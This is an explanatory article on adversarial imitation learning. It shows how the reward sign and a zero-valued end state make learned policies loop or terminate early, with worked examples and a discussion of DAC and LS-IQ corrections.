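# Missing termination costs in adversarial imitation learning, and why the learned policies loop

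## How a discriminator's reward and the end of an episode interact

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it instead of from a hand-written score. Adversarial imitation learning methods train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and use its output as a score for the learner to raise. These methods can work from a handful of recordings, but they have a known fault in which the learner may copy most of what the expert did and then circle or hover near the goal without ever finishing. The sign of the score and the value that the training program gives to the end of a task together cause this fault.

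### States, actions and returns

Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug from the kitchen counter to the table. At each time step, the control program reads the state (the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the mug) and picks an action (a set of motor commands). The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task, and it ends when the mug stands on the table. To make a demonstration, a person steers the arm through the task while the program stores each state and action.

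The most direct use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors then carry the arm into positions that the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to go by, and the errors compound. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method (GAIL for short) that lets the learner practise in the environment by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning every action earns a number, the reward, and training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones shrunk:

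G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward delayed by 100 steps counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calculates that a constant reward R received at every step forever has a discounted sum of R/(1−γ). For R = 1, that is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This matters for looping policies because a very small reward that recurs at every step can outweigh a large one received once.

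### GAIL's training loop

GAIL starts from a fixed set of demonstrations and never asks the expert for more. It then repeats five steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record every state-action pair.
2. Label the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, and train the discriminator to predict the label. Its output D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. The training loss is −ln D on an expert pair and −ln(1−D) on a learner pair, so confident mistakes cost the most.
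3. Hold the discriminator fixed and convert its output on each of the learner's steps into a reward.
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that actions leading to a higher return become more likely. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can move the policy.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

If a state-action pair makes up a share p of the expert's data and a share q of the learner's, and both data sets count equally, the best possible discriminator outputs D = p/(p+q). When the policy matches the expert perfectly, p equals q and D is 0.5 for every pair. The discriminator then no longer distinguishes good steps from bad, so Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward function in its own right.

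Ho and Ermon's original paper uses the opposite convention, in which D is high for the learner and the policy minimises the cost ln D. Most modern code, as Santana notes, treats the expert as class 1. Converting to that convention replaces D with 1−D, and negating the cost then gives the reward −ln(1−D).

### Three rewards from one classifier

Of the many possible functions for step 3, three are common, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) discusses all three. The positive reward, −ln(1−D), is GAIL's original reward after the conversion. The negative reward is ln(D). The log-ratio reward, ln(D) − ln(1−D), comes from AIRL, an algorithm by Fu and colleagues that aims to recover a reward that stays useful when the environment changes.

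| Reward | Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −ln(1−D) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| Negative | ln(D) | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| Log-ratio | ln(D) − ln(1−D) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

The positive, negative and log-ratio rewards all rise with D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step is the expert's, so they rank steps in the same order. They differ in where they reach zero. The positive reward is still 0.105 for a step that the discriminator rates as 90% likely to be the learner's, and the negative reward is still −0.105 for a step that it rates as 90% likely to be the expert's. The log-ratio reward is the sum of the other two and crosses zero at D = 0.5.

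GAIL's original reward is positive everywhere because Ho and Ermon's derivation allows only cost functions that are negative everywhere, and the reward is the negated cost. This does no harm in their setting, because they assume that every policy runs forever. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … then sum to 1/(1−γ) for every policy, so adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c/(1−γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

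When episodes can end, their total reward depends on their length. The discount weights over n steps sum to (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 9.6 for 10 steps and 63.4 for 100. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere and the positive reward is 0.693 at each step, so a 10-step episode has a return of 6.6 and a 100-step episode has a return of 43.9. The return then depends only on episode length, not on resemblance to the expert, and the next policy update pushes the policy towards longer episodes until the discriminator learns to score the extra steps lower.

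### What zero means after the end

Reinforcement learning usually represents the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always yields zero reward. As *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes, this allows the return to be written as an infinite sum even for a task that stops. Once the mug is on the table, for example, the episode formally continues forever in the absorbing state. Most programs never simulate this state and instead stop adding rewards, which gives the same return. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that imitation learning code often assigns zero reward in this way without anyone having decided that it should.

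In ordinary reinforcement learning the zero causes little trouble, because whoever writes the rewards can take it into account. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of a robot that must escape from a maze and receives −1 for every step it spends inside. Escaping is worthwhile because zero is better than −1. If the robot received +1 per step instead, the same zero would make escape the worst outcome. In adversarial imitation learning, the level of the rewards relative to the zero follows from the formula chosen in step 3, and nobody sets it deliberately.

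The comparison that decides between stopping and going on is short. Write r_end for the reward of a step that ends the episode, r_go for the reward of a step that does not, V for the return expected from the next state onwards, and V_end for the value of having finished. Going on gives the higher return when

r_go + γV > r_end + γV_end.

With V_end fixed at zero, the condition for continuing to be better than ending becomes γV > r_end − r_go. The right-hand side is how much higher the discriminator's reward is for the finishing step than for the continuing step. The left-hand side is the discounted future return from continuing, which cannot be negative under the positive reward, however badly the policy behaves.

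Suppose the robot is holding the mug just above the table. Setting it down has D = 0.9 and earns 2.303. Hovering for a step has D = 0.1, earns 0.105 and leaves everything where it was. Hovering once and then setting the mug down returns r_go + γr_end, so delaying increases the return whenever r_go is greater than (1−γ)r_end. At γ = 0.99, the delay loses 0.023 to discounting and gains 0.105. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the best policy under these rewards is to hover forever, which returns 10.5. A discount factor below about 0.954 would reverse the result, but rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead would then have little effect on the policy.

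These figures assume a fixed discriminator, but in GAIL it keeps learning. If the learner hovers and the expert never did, D for hovering will fall, and once it drops below about 0.023, finishing will again give the higher return. How far D falls depends on the demonstrations. The expert's arm also passed through the space above the table, perhaps slowly, and a discriminator that scores one state-action pair at a time cannot distinguish the first pass from the fiftieth. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as loops, or small movements that keep the learner close to states on the expert's path. They work through an example with three states and note that Ng and colleagues described such behaviour in 1999, in research on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner.

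The negative reward reverses the incentive, so the robot can do better by ending the episode early. Suppose the episode also ends if the mug breaks on the floor, and the robot is ten steps from the table. Ten ordinary steps at D = 0.5 give a discounted return of −6.6. Dropping the mug at once, which the expert never did, gives −4.6 if D = 0.01 for that action. Dropping it gives the higher return until D for that action falls to about 0.0013.

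### Survival bias and termination bias

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two distortions survival bias, a preference for prolonging the episode, and termination bias, a preference for ending it as soon as possible. Both come from the form of the reward rather than from the demonstrations, and the paper traces them to the implicit zero reward at the terminal state. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, also treats this automatic zero as an implementation error whose direction depends on the sign of the learned reward. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) repeats the warning for robot manipulation tasks that end on success.

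With either bias, a method can do well on a task that suits the bias while learning almost nothing from the expert. When episodes end in failure, as when a walking robot falls over, a preference for long episodes is roughly what the task requires. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation learning code, gives two standard test problems that a program can learn from the sign of the reward alone. One is balancing a pole on a cart, where longer episodes are better, and the other is driving a car up a hill, where shorter episodes are better.

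Researchers disagree about whether the log-ratio reward escapes both biases. Jena and colleagues call it neutral, arguing that in a loop, the negative rewards for steps unlike the expert's cancel the positive rewards for steps like the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues object that early in training the discriminator easily separates the learner from the expert, so D is low on most of the learner's steps and most rewards are negative. The policy then learns to end episodes early before it has learned anything else. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different stages of training. A reward that can take either sign has no fixed bias, and its bias at any point depends on the discriminator's current accuracy. Kostrikov and colleagues prefer to keep the formula and learn a reward for the absorbing state, so that V_end is no longer zero by default.

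### Episodes that end and episodes that a time limit cuts off

If a robot hovered forever, its training would never end, so programmers set a limit, say 200 steps, after which the simulation resets. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* lists preventing endless wandering in circles as one reason for such limits. The foundation maintains Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks. Gymnasium distinguishes termination, when the task itself ends, from truncation, when something outside the task stops the run.

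The distinction matters because most algorithms estimate a return before the episode is complete. They bootstrap, adding the reward just received, r, to γ times their current estimate of the next state's value, V. After a true ending, the target is r alone. After a cut-off, the task could have continued, so the target remains r + γV. Older versions of the interface reported both events with a single "done" signal, and much published code gave truncated states a value of zero. In July 2022, the foundation's developers checked the four tutorials that Google ranked highest for one popular algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

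Some time limits are part of the task. If the robot has 30 seconds to serve the coffee and the attempt then counts as over, the limit is a true ending, and Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* calls for including the remaining time in the policy's observations. Pardo and colleagues show why with a two-state problem. The agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it is trapped and receives a reward of -1 per step until time runs out. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, but a policy that can't observe the remaining time can't carry it out.

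A training time limit ends the episode but doesn't remove a survival-biased learner's incentive to prolong it. If the program handles the cut-off correctly, hovering above the table is still valued at 10.5, as though it would continue forever. If the program wrongly treats a 200-step limit as a true ending, hovering for the whole episode is worth 9.1, still about four times the 2.3 for setting the mug down.

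## A three-state problem in which a loop outscores the demonstration

The scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the hovering robot were assumptions. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task small enough to calculate the discriminator's outputs exactly, and a loop still earns more than the demonstration. The task has two ordinary states, s1 and s2, and a goal state, g, where the episode ends. From s1 the learner can only move to s2. From s2 it can move to g or back to s1. For the household robot, s1 might be the arm above the counter, s2 the arm above the table, and g the mug standing on the table.

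The expert takes the shortest route, s1 → s2 → g, in two steps. The learner returns to s1 once before it finishes, s1 → s2 → s1 → s2 → g, and takes four steps.

### From visits to rewards

The discriminator's best output for each step is D = p/(p+q), where p is the step's share of the expert's steps and q is its share of the learner's. The forward step is one of the expert's two steps and two of the learner's four, so both shares are 1/2 and D is 1/2. Finishing is one of the expert's two steps and one of the learner's four, so D = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D for that step is 0.

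| Step | Expert's share | Learner's share | D | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, s1 → s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Back, s2 → s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish, s2 → g | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 3. The table uses natural logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which path scores higher.

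At γ = 0.99 the two returns are

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

loop: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

The loop returns 37% more than the demonstration, even though the discriminator is optimal and correctly assigns the backward step zero reward. Stepping back lets the learner earn the forward reward a second time. The learner can still collect the finishing reward two steps later, and the delay reduces it by only 2%.

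Write r_f for the forward reward and r_g for the finishing reward. The expert's return is r_f + γr_g, and the loop's is r_f + γ²r_f + γ³r_g. The expert's is higher only if

r_f < r_g × (1 − γ²)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 the factor on the right is 0.0201, so the inequality holds only if the forward reward is less than about a fiftieth of the finishing reward. Here the forward reward is 63% of the finishing reward, and the inequality holds only if γ is below about 0.73.

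Jena and colleagues make the argument for demonstrations of any length, not just for three states. They use an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and nothing for any other. A learner that alternates forever between an expert action and a wrong one collects this reward on every second step. At γ = 0.99, looping this way gives a higher return than finishing when the expert has fewer than about 70 steps left, and every demonstration that ends reaches that point.

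A memoryless policy cannot step back exactly once, because it has to treat its first and second visits to s2 alike. But it can step back half the time, which averages one loop per episode and produces the same shares as in the table. If these rewards stayed fixed, reinforcement learning would not stop at one loop, because a learner that loops forever earns 0.693 on every second step, for a return of 34.8.

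### Would further training remove the loop?

The example faces a serious objection because the rewards do not stay fixed. Ho and Ermon showed that GAIL, apart from an optional bonus for randomness, minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so only the expert's policy can be at the minimum, which rules out a learner that steps back.

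The theorem also has a plausible mechanism behind it. The more the learner loops, the rarer finishing becomes in its data, so D for finishing rises and finishing earns a higher reward. On this view, Kostrikov and colleagues describe a passing stage of training. Several later works, including *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, repeat the guarantee specifically for the positive reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that GAIL succeeds in matching the expert on many tasks.

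Kostrikov and colleagues say only that GAIL can converge to the expert in this example for some values of γ and not for others. The calculations below, which do not appear in their paper, extend the example using the same arithmetic.

The objection says training should end when the learner matches the expert. At that point D is 1/2 for both the forward step and the finishing step, so each has a reward of 0.693. Neither the expert nor the learner ever steps back, so the data do not determine D for that step. We assign it a reward of zero, the lowest value the positive reward can take and the one most favourable to the objection. From s2, the learner gets 0.693 if it finishes immediately. If it steps back, steps forward and then finishes, it gets 0 + 0.99 × 0.693 + 0.99² × 0.693 = 1.37, about twice as much. The next policy update therefore moves the learner away from the expert.

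The mechanism in the objection then begins to work, and the reward for finishing rises. Suppose the learner finishes on a fraction f of its visits to s2 and steps back on the rest. Forward steps are half of all its steps whatever f is, so D for the forward step stays at 1/2 and its reward at 0.693. Finishing makes up f/2 of the learner's steps, so D for finishing is 1/(1+f) and its reward is ln(1 + 1/f).

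| How often the learner finishes from s2 | D for finishing | Return from finishing now | Return from one more loop, then finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Half the time | 0.667 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Once in 100 visits | 0.990 | 4.62 | 5.21 |
| Once in a million visits | 0.999999 | 13.82 | 14.23 |
| Never, with 1 − D held at 10⁻⁸ | almost 1 | 18.42 | 18.74 |

One more loop is better in every row. Rearranging the expert's inequality shows that finishing would be better only if its reward exceeded γr_f/(1 − γ²), about 34.5. This is also the return from stepping back at s2 and looping forever, so the same threshold applies when comparing finishing with any number of further loops.

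When the learner never finishes, the ideal D for finishing is exactly 1, which makes the positive reward infinite. Programs can't use an infinite reward, so a common precaution is to keep 1 − D from falling below a small floor such as 10⁻⁸. This caps the reward at −ln(10⁻⁸) = 18.4, and in the three-state problem any cap below 34.5 makes the loop permanent. Some methods set the cap lower still. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes one called CREDO, which clips the positive reward at a chosen maximum because the reward's steep rise near D = 1 makes training unstable.

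Without a floor or a cap, the two forces eventually balance, but at a policy far from the expert's. The finishing reward reaches 34.5 when f is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the learner finishes about once in a quadrillion visits to s2.

Smaller policy updates wouldn't change this. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) points out that a discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and can become invalid if the policy changes too much at once, which is a good reason for small updates in general. In this problem, however, the comparison favours another loop at every value of f above 10⁻¹⁵, so smaller updates only slow the policy's progress to the same result.

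*DERAIL* reports a similar result in an adaptation of the three-state problem, where the learner can move back and forth between the first two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early. The true score, which the learner never receives, is −1 per step, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. The researchers trained three public implementations of GAIL for 500,000 steps each, with 15 random seeds and 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations. Two of the implementations prolonged the episodes and scored worse than a random policy. The third matched the expert's score but failed a matching task with +1 per step, where the best policy is to keep going, so its success on the first task came from a bias toward ending episodes.

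Half a million steps is at least 50,000 episodes of this length, and demonstrations were not scarce. The ten-step limit also makes looping less rewarding than in the calculation, because a loop can collect at most five forward rewards per episode. The researchers mostly used each program's default settings, so better tuning might have changed the scores, but tuning alone seems unlikely to explain failures in opposite directions on twin tasks.

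### Proportions and totals

Ho and Ermon's theorem is correct, but it concerns episodes that never end, where every policy has the same total discount weight, 100 at γ = 0.99. Two policies with the same proportions of discounted visits to each state-action pair therefore also have the same discounted number of visits to each pair. When episodes can end, the total weight depends on their length. The expert's two steps have a total weight of 1.99, while an endless loop has a weight of 100.

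The discriminator cannot detect this difference because it scores one state-action pair at a time and trains on equal amounts of data from the expert and the learner, however many episodes it took to gather them. Arenz and Neumann show that a classifier trained in this way recovers the ratio of two densities, which are proportions and so don't reflect the total number of steps in an episode. Forward steps make up half of the expert's data and half of the looping learner's data, so D for the forward step is 1/2 whether the learner takes that step once per episode or a million times. The return, however, grows with each repetition. The discriminator does detect the backward steps, but under the positive reward the lowest reward it can give them is zero.

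Arenz and Neumann's derivation shows how the discriminator could compare visits per episode. If the two classes differ in size, the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes is added to the classifier's log-odds. Training on one whole episode from each side would thus lower D on every step of a learner whose episodes were too long. In the three-state problem, the forward reward would shrink as the loops multiplied, and the balance would come when the learner visited s2 about 71 times before finishing, which is far fewer than a quadrillion but still more than the expert's single visit.

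The rest of the gap comes from the zero reward after the episode ends. When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 for both of the expert's steps under either way of counting, so another forward step still earns a reward of 0.693, while the reward after finishing is zero. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the theory avoids this by padding each finished demonstration with endless repeats of the absorbing state, which has a learned reward like any other state. With the padding, 98 of the 100 units of weight in the expert's demonstration lie in the absorbing state, and a learner that loops forever has none there. Programs that drop the padding remove this main difference between the demonstration and the loop. Kostrikov and colleagues restore it by learning a reward for the end state.

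The missing padding is a separate problem from a better-known obstacle to GAIL's convergence, the entropy term, which gives the policy a bonus for randomness. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proved that this term keeps GAIL from settling at the expert's policy even with unlimited data. Setting the bonus to zero restores the equilibrium in its analysis, but that analysis also assumes endless episodes, in which a constant reward gives a learner that matches the expert no reason to change. The three-state problem has no entropy bonus, and the learner still leaves the expert's policy, because stepping back is worth 1.37 and finishing is worth 0.69. Ho and Ermon used the bonus on only one of their tasks, so in most of their experiments how episodes end matters more than the entropy term.

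Luo and colleagues' remedy includes a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2. This term reduced oscillation in their experiments, including when they added it to Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, and it may well steady training in general. On its own it would not prevent this loop, because the learner starts to leave the expert's policy when the output is 1/2 on both of the expert's steps.

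A similar omission occurs in contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to reach goals by comparing the futures that follow from different states and actions. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies what happens when a failure ends an episode. The future that would have followed is missing from the comparison, so the method overestimates how good the action was. The paper's two corrections bring the missing total back into the calculation, and they improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. The bias there comes from failures rather than successful endings, but in both cases a method that compares only relative frequencies does not account for how much future the ending removed.

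Whether the algorithm or the code is at fault depends partly on how the algorithm is defined. According to a blog post, *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods & Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), one reviewer of Kostrikov and colleagues' paper objected that the problems came from incorrect implementations of the task, not from the algorithms. In the abstract of the 2019 published version, Kostrikov and colleagues also attribute the problems to standard implementations. That seems fair for GAIL, since the theorem holds once the padding is there. It is less fair for AIRL. In Gleave and Toyer's account of AIRL's training loss, the sum stops before the absorbing state, because an undiscounted sum over endless repeats would diverge. Code that implemented this formula exactly would still have no way to learn the value of finishing.

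## Robot tasks and a learned reward for the end state

If the three-state calculation also holds for robots, the positive reward should help on tasks where the aim is to keep going and hurt on tasks where the aim is to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues tried both kinds of task in simulation. They also proposed learning a reward for the end state from the demonstrations, as the program does for every other state, and later methods have adapted this remedy.

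### A hopping robot with no teacher

Hopper is a standard simulated task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so every step earned the same positive reward of 0.693 and training used no demonstrations. The robot still reached episode scores of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning.

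Neither figure is evidence of imitation. Hopper's own score, which the learner never receives, includes one point for each step that the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still throughout would therefore score about 1,000. The researchers also followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which made behavioural cloning a weak baseline. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has complete demonstrations. The experiment does show that a method can get a third of the way to expert level on Hopper from the sign of its reward alone, so a middling score on this task is poor evidence that a discriminator has learned anything.

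### A robot arm that has to finish

For the opposite case, Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm above a table with three blocks. In one task, Kuka-Reach, the gripper has to reach a specified block in as few frames as possible. In the other, Kuka-PushNext, it has to push one block along the table until the block is next to another. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality, steering the gripper with a hand-held controller.

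With the positive reward and the usual reward of zero after the episode ended, the arm completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour, even from 600 demonstrations with no steps removed. Too little data is very unlikely to be the reason, because the same researchers used only four demonstrations, with steps removed, for their walking and hopping tasks. The human recordings were noisy and sometimes indirect, but the researchers' own algorithm learned quickly from them.

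### How Discriminator-Actor-Critic learns the value of finishing

The algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic or DAC, makes the absorbing state visible to the discriminator. It does so in five steps.

1. Add one number, an indicator, to the description of every state. The indicator is 0 in ordinary states. In the absorbing state it is 1 and all the other numbers are 0.
2. Take each demonstration that reached a true ending and make its last transition lead into the absorbing state. Then append one extra transition, from the absorbing state to itself.
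3. Do the same to each of the learner's episodes. An episode that a time limit cut off gets neither change, because the task had not ended.
4. Train the discriminator on both sets of data, including the new transitions. Its output for the absorbing state gives an end-state reward, r_A, through the same formula as any other reward.
5. Train the policy on a return that keeps collecting r_A after the episode is over.

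For the household robot, the joint angles and the mug's position would become zero once the mug stood on the table, and the indicator would become 1. Every demonstration contains this state, but a learner that hovers forever never reaches it, so the discriminator can now detect its absence from the learner's data.

If r_T is the reward for the last ordinary step, the return from that step onwards is

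r_T + γr_A + γ²r_A + … = r_T + γr_A/(1−γ).

The value of having finished, V_end, is thus r_A/(1−γ) instead of zero. At γ = 0.99 it is a hundred times the end-state reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues tried using this formula directly and found it much less stable than letting the value estimate build up gradually through repeated updates on the transition from the absorbing state to itself. A likely reason is that r_A changes whenever the discriminator does, and the formula multiplies each change by 99 and applies it at once.

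DAC also aimed to reduce the amount of practice that imitation needs. GAIL discards each batch of episodes after one update and can take 25 million steps to learn a task. DAC stores and reuses old episodes, recalculating their rewards with the latest discriminator each time. This cut the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average. DAC also outscored GAIL on all the standard locomotion tasks within the first million steps. The two methods differ in their reinforcement learning algorithm as well as their treatment of the end state, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the end-state reward.

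*Submission for issue #63* (vluzko, 2019), an early attempt to repeat the work, rebuilt the algorithm from its pseudocode. One reviewer said the attempt matched the published performance on two of four locomotion tasks. Another noted that the experiments used a single random seed and that the write-up only speculated about whether a change in the handling of end states explained some of the differences.

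### The three-state problem with its end state restored

In the three-state problem, a learner that matched the expert could earn 0.69 by finishing from s2, or 1.37 by stepping back and going round once more. DAC reverses that order. When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 for the forward step, the finishing step and the absorbing state, so each earns 0.693 under the positive reward. Stepping back still earns zero. From s2 the two returns are

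finish: 0.693 + 0.99 × 69.3 = 69.3

loop once: 0 + 0.99 × 0.693 + 0.99² × 69.3 = 68.6.

The payments now never stop, and stepping back means going without one of them. A learner that looped forever would return only 34.5.

The margin between 69.3 and 68.6 looks thin, but the preference for finishing is robust. Suppose the finishing step and the absorbing state earn the same reward, r_A, and the forward step earns r_f. Finishing then beats another loop whenever

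r_A > r_f × γ/(1 + γ),

which at γ = 0.99 means that r_A must be more than about half of r_f. With the usual zero after the end, the finishing reward had to be about fifty times the forward reward.

The same arithmetic applies to a learner that has already begun to loop. The table assumes an ideal discriminator and one absorbing transition per finished episode, as in DAC's pseudocode. These figures extend the example and are not from the original paper.

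| How often the learner finishes from s2 | Forward reward | End-state reward | Return from finishing now | Return from one more loop, then finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.693 | 0.693 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| Half the time | 0.606 | 0.981 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| Once in 100 visits | 0.513 | 4.220 | 422 | 414 |

Finishing gives the higher return in every row, and the difference grows as the learner loops more. Defenders of GAIL expected further training to correct the looping on its own. This correction was too weak when the reward for finishing arrived only once, but it works when that reward recurs at every later step.

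The advantage of finishing depends on the detour containing a step unlike the expert's. If the robot could delay using only steps that the discriminator scores at 1/2, delaying and finishing would both return 69.3, and the rewards would favour finishing again only after longer episodes had changed the proportions in the data. The learner must also finish at least once by chance, because its value estimates come from its own stored episodes and cannot include a state it has never entered.

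DAC uses a single absorbing state for every kind of ending, which causes trouble in tasks that can end in more than one way. Later critics also objected that the ending of an episode can leak information about the task.

### Two changes in the Kuka comparison

Kostrikov and colleagues attribute the Kuka result to handling the absorbing state. However, the arm that failed used the positive reward, while DAC's pseudocode computes the log-ratio reward. If the Kuka runs followed the pseudocode, the comparison changed both the reward and the handling of the absorbing state, and either change could have stopped the arm from delaying.

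In the three-state problem with the log-ratio reward, a learner that matches the expert earns zero for both the forward step and finishing. A step back, which the expert never takes, earns a large negative reward, so looping is worse than finishing even if the end state has zero value. Changing the formula therefore fixes this example without the indicator or the absorbing transitions.

The researchers object that the log-ratio reward favours early endings at the start of training, but this matters only where an episode can end without success. If Kuka episodes could end only in success, a preference for ending early would have pushed the arm towards the block, and the log-ratio reward might have been enough on its own. Two more runs would settle the question, one with the positive reward and a learned reward for the end state, and the other with the log-ratio reward and the usual zero for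 the end state.

A separate experiment in the same paper is better controlled, because it keeps AIRL's discriminator and log-ratio reward and changes only whether end-state rewards are learned. Kostrikov and colleagues use it to support their claim that the log-ratio reward also needs learned end-state rewards to avoid early termination. The experiment does not show how much learned end-state rewards would help the positive reward on the Kuka arm, the case most directly relevant to the theory of looping.

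Anyone who reimplements DAC also has to check the sign convention for the discriminator D, because the printed equations are inconsistent. The training objective pushes D towards 1 on the learner's steps, but the rewards make sense only if D is high for the expert. The replication attempt also revealed a sign error in one of the submitted paper's equations.

### Learning values without a discriminator

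Because the fault lies in the value of the end state, a method can have it without having a discriminator at all. Many reinforcement learning programs train a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V(s), as before, is the return expected from state s onwards. The Bellman equation connects them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′),

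where s′ is the next state, and the program averages over the possibilities if chance plays a part. Normally the reward r is known and training finds Q.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, turned the equation round:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

They call the right-hand side the inverse soft Bellman operator. "Soft" means that V includes the bonus for randomness. For example, an action with Q = 50 that leads to a state with V = 50 has an implied reward of 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one. A program can therefore search for a Q-function directly and recover the reward afterwards.

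The Q-function also determines the best policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Q replaces both the discriminator and the separate reward, so the policy and discriminator are no longer trained against each other. Training adjusts Q so that the implied reward is high on the expert's steps and low on the learner's, and a penalty keeps rewards from growing too large. In tasks with continuous actions, such as motor torques, the program still trains a separate network to approximate the policy that Q implies.

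The method did very well on standard locomotion tasks with a single demonstration. On Humanoid, where a simulated human figure has to run without falling, it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. DAC scored 381 even though it learns a reward for the end state, so learning that reward evidently does not make a method good in other respects.

But the derivation of IQ-Learn, like GAIL's, assumes that episodes never end. When one does end, the program needs a value for the absorbing state, and the implementation uses zero. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, write the operator that results as

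r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1−ν)γV(s′),

where ν is 1 if s′ is terminal and 0 otherwise. On the last step the second term vanishes and the implied reward is simply Q. Whatever training does to the reward of that step, it does to the whole value of ending there.

### Why falling over looks cheap

In practice, IQ-Learn applies its penalty on large rewards to the expert's and the learner's data together. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that training then amounts to fitting fixed target rewards, r_max on the expert's steps and r_min on the learner's. With their Humanoid settings, these targets are +2 and −2.

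When a step occurs in both the expert's and the learner's data, its ideal reward lies between the rewards for steps found only in one set or the other. If the step makes up a share p of the expert's data and q of the learner's, the reward is 2(p−q)/(p+q). An ideal discriminator would output D = p/(p+q) for the same step, so the reward equals 4D − 2. IQ-Learn has no discriminator, but its reward, written this way, behaves like a bounded version of the log-ratio reward and is also zero at D = 0.5.

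A reward of this shape gives the policy no incentive to loop through steps unlike the expert's, but it causes the opposite fault, termination bias, which is an incentive to end the episode early. Consider a walking robot early in training, when almost nothing it does resembles the expert. Each step earns about −2. If the robot staggers on for 50 steps and then falls, its discounted return is about −80. With the end state's reward fixed at zero, falling at once gives a much better return of about −2.

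The corrected operator in LS-IQ puts the missing value back:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ[(1−ν)V(s′) + νV(s_A)], with V(s_A) = r_A/(1−γ).

Here s_A is the absorbing state, and r_A equals r_max when the transition comes from a demonstration and r_min when it comes from the learner. At γ = 0.99, an ending has a value of +200 in the expert's data and −200 in the learner's. If the expert and the learner end their episodes in the same way, the fitted value lies between the two. A fall that only the learner has now returns −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200, the same as staggering on forever. The learner therefore no longer gains anything by falling, and a single step that resembles the expert's makes staying upright the better choice.

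V(s_A) comes from the same closed-form expression that destabilised DAC. The expression is safer here because the targets stay fixed at +2 and −2, whereas DAC's end-state reward changes as its discriminator trains.

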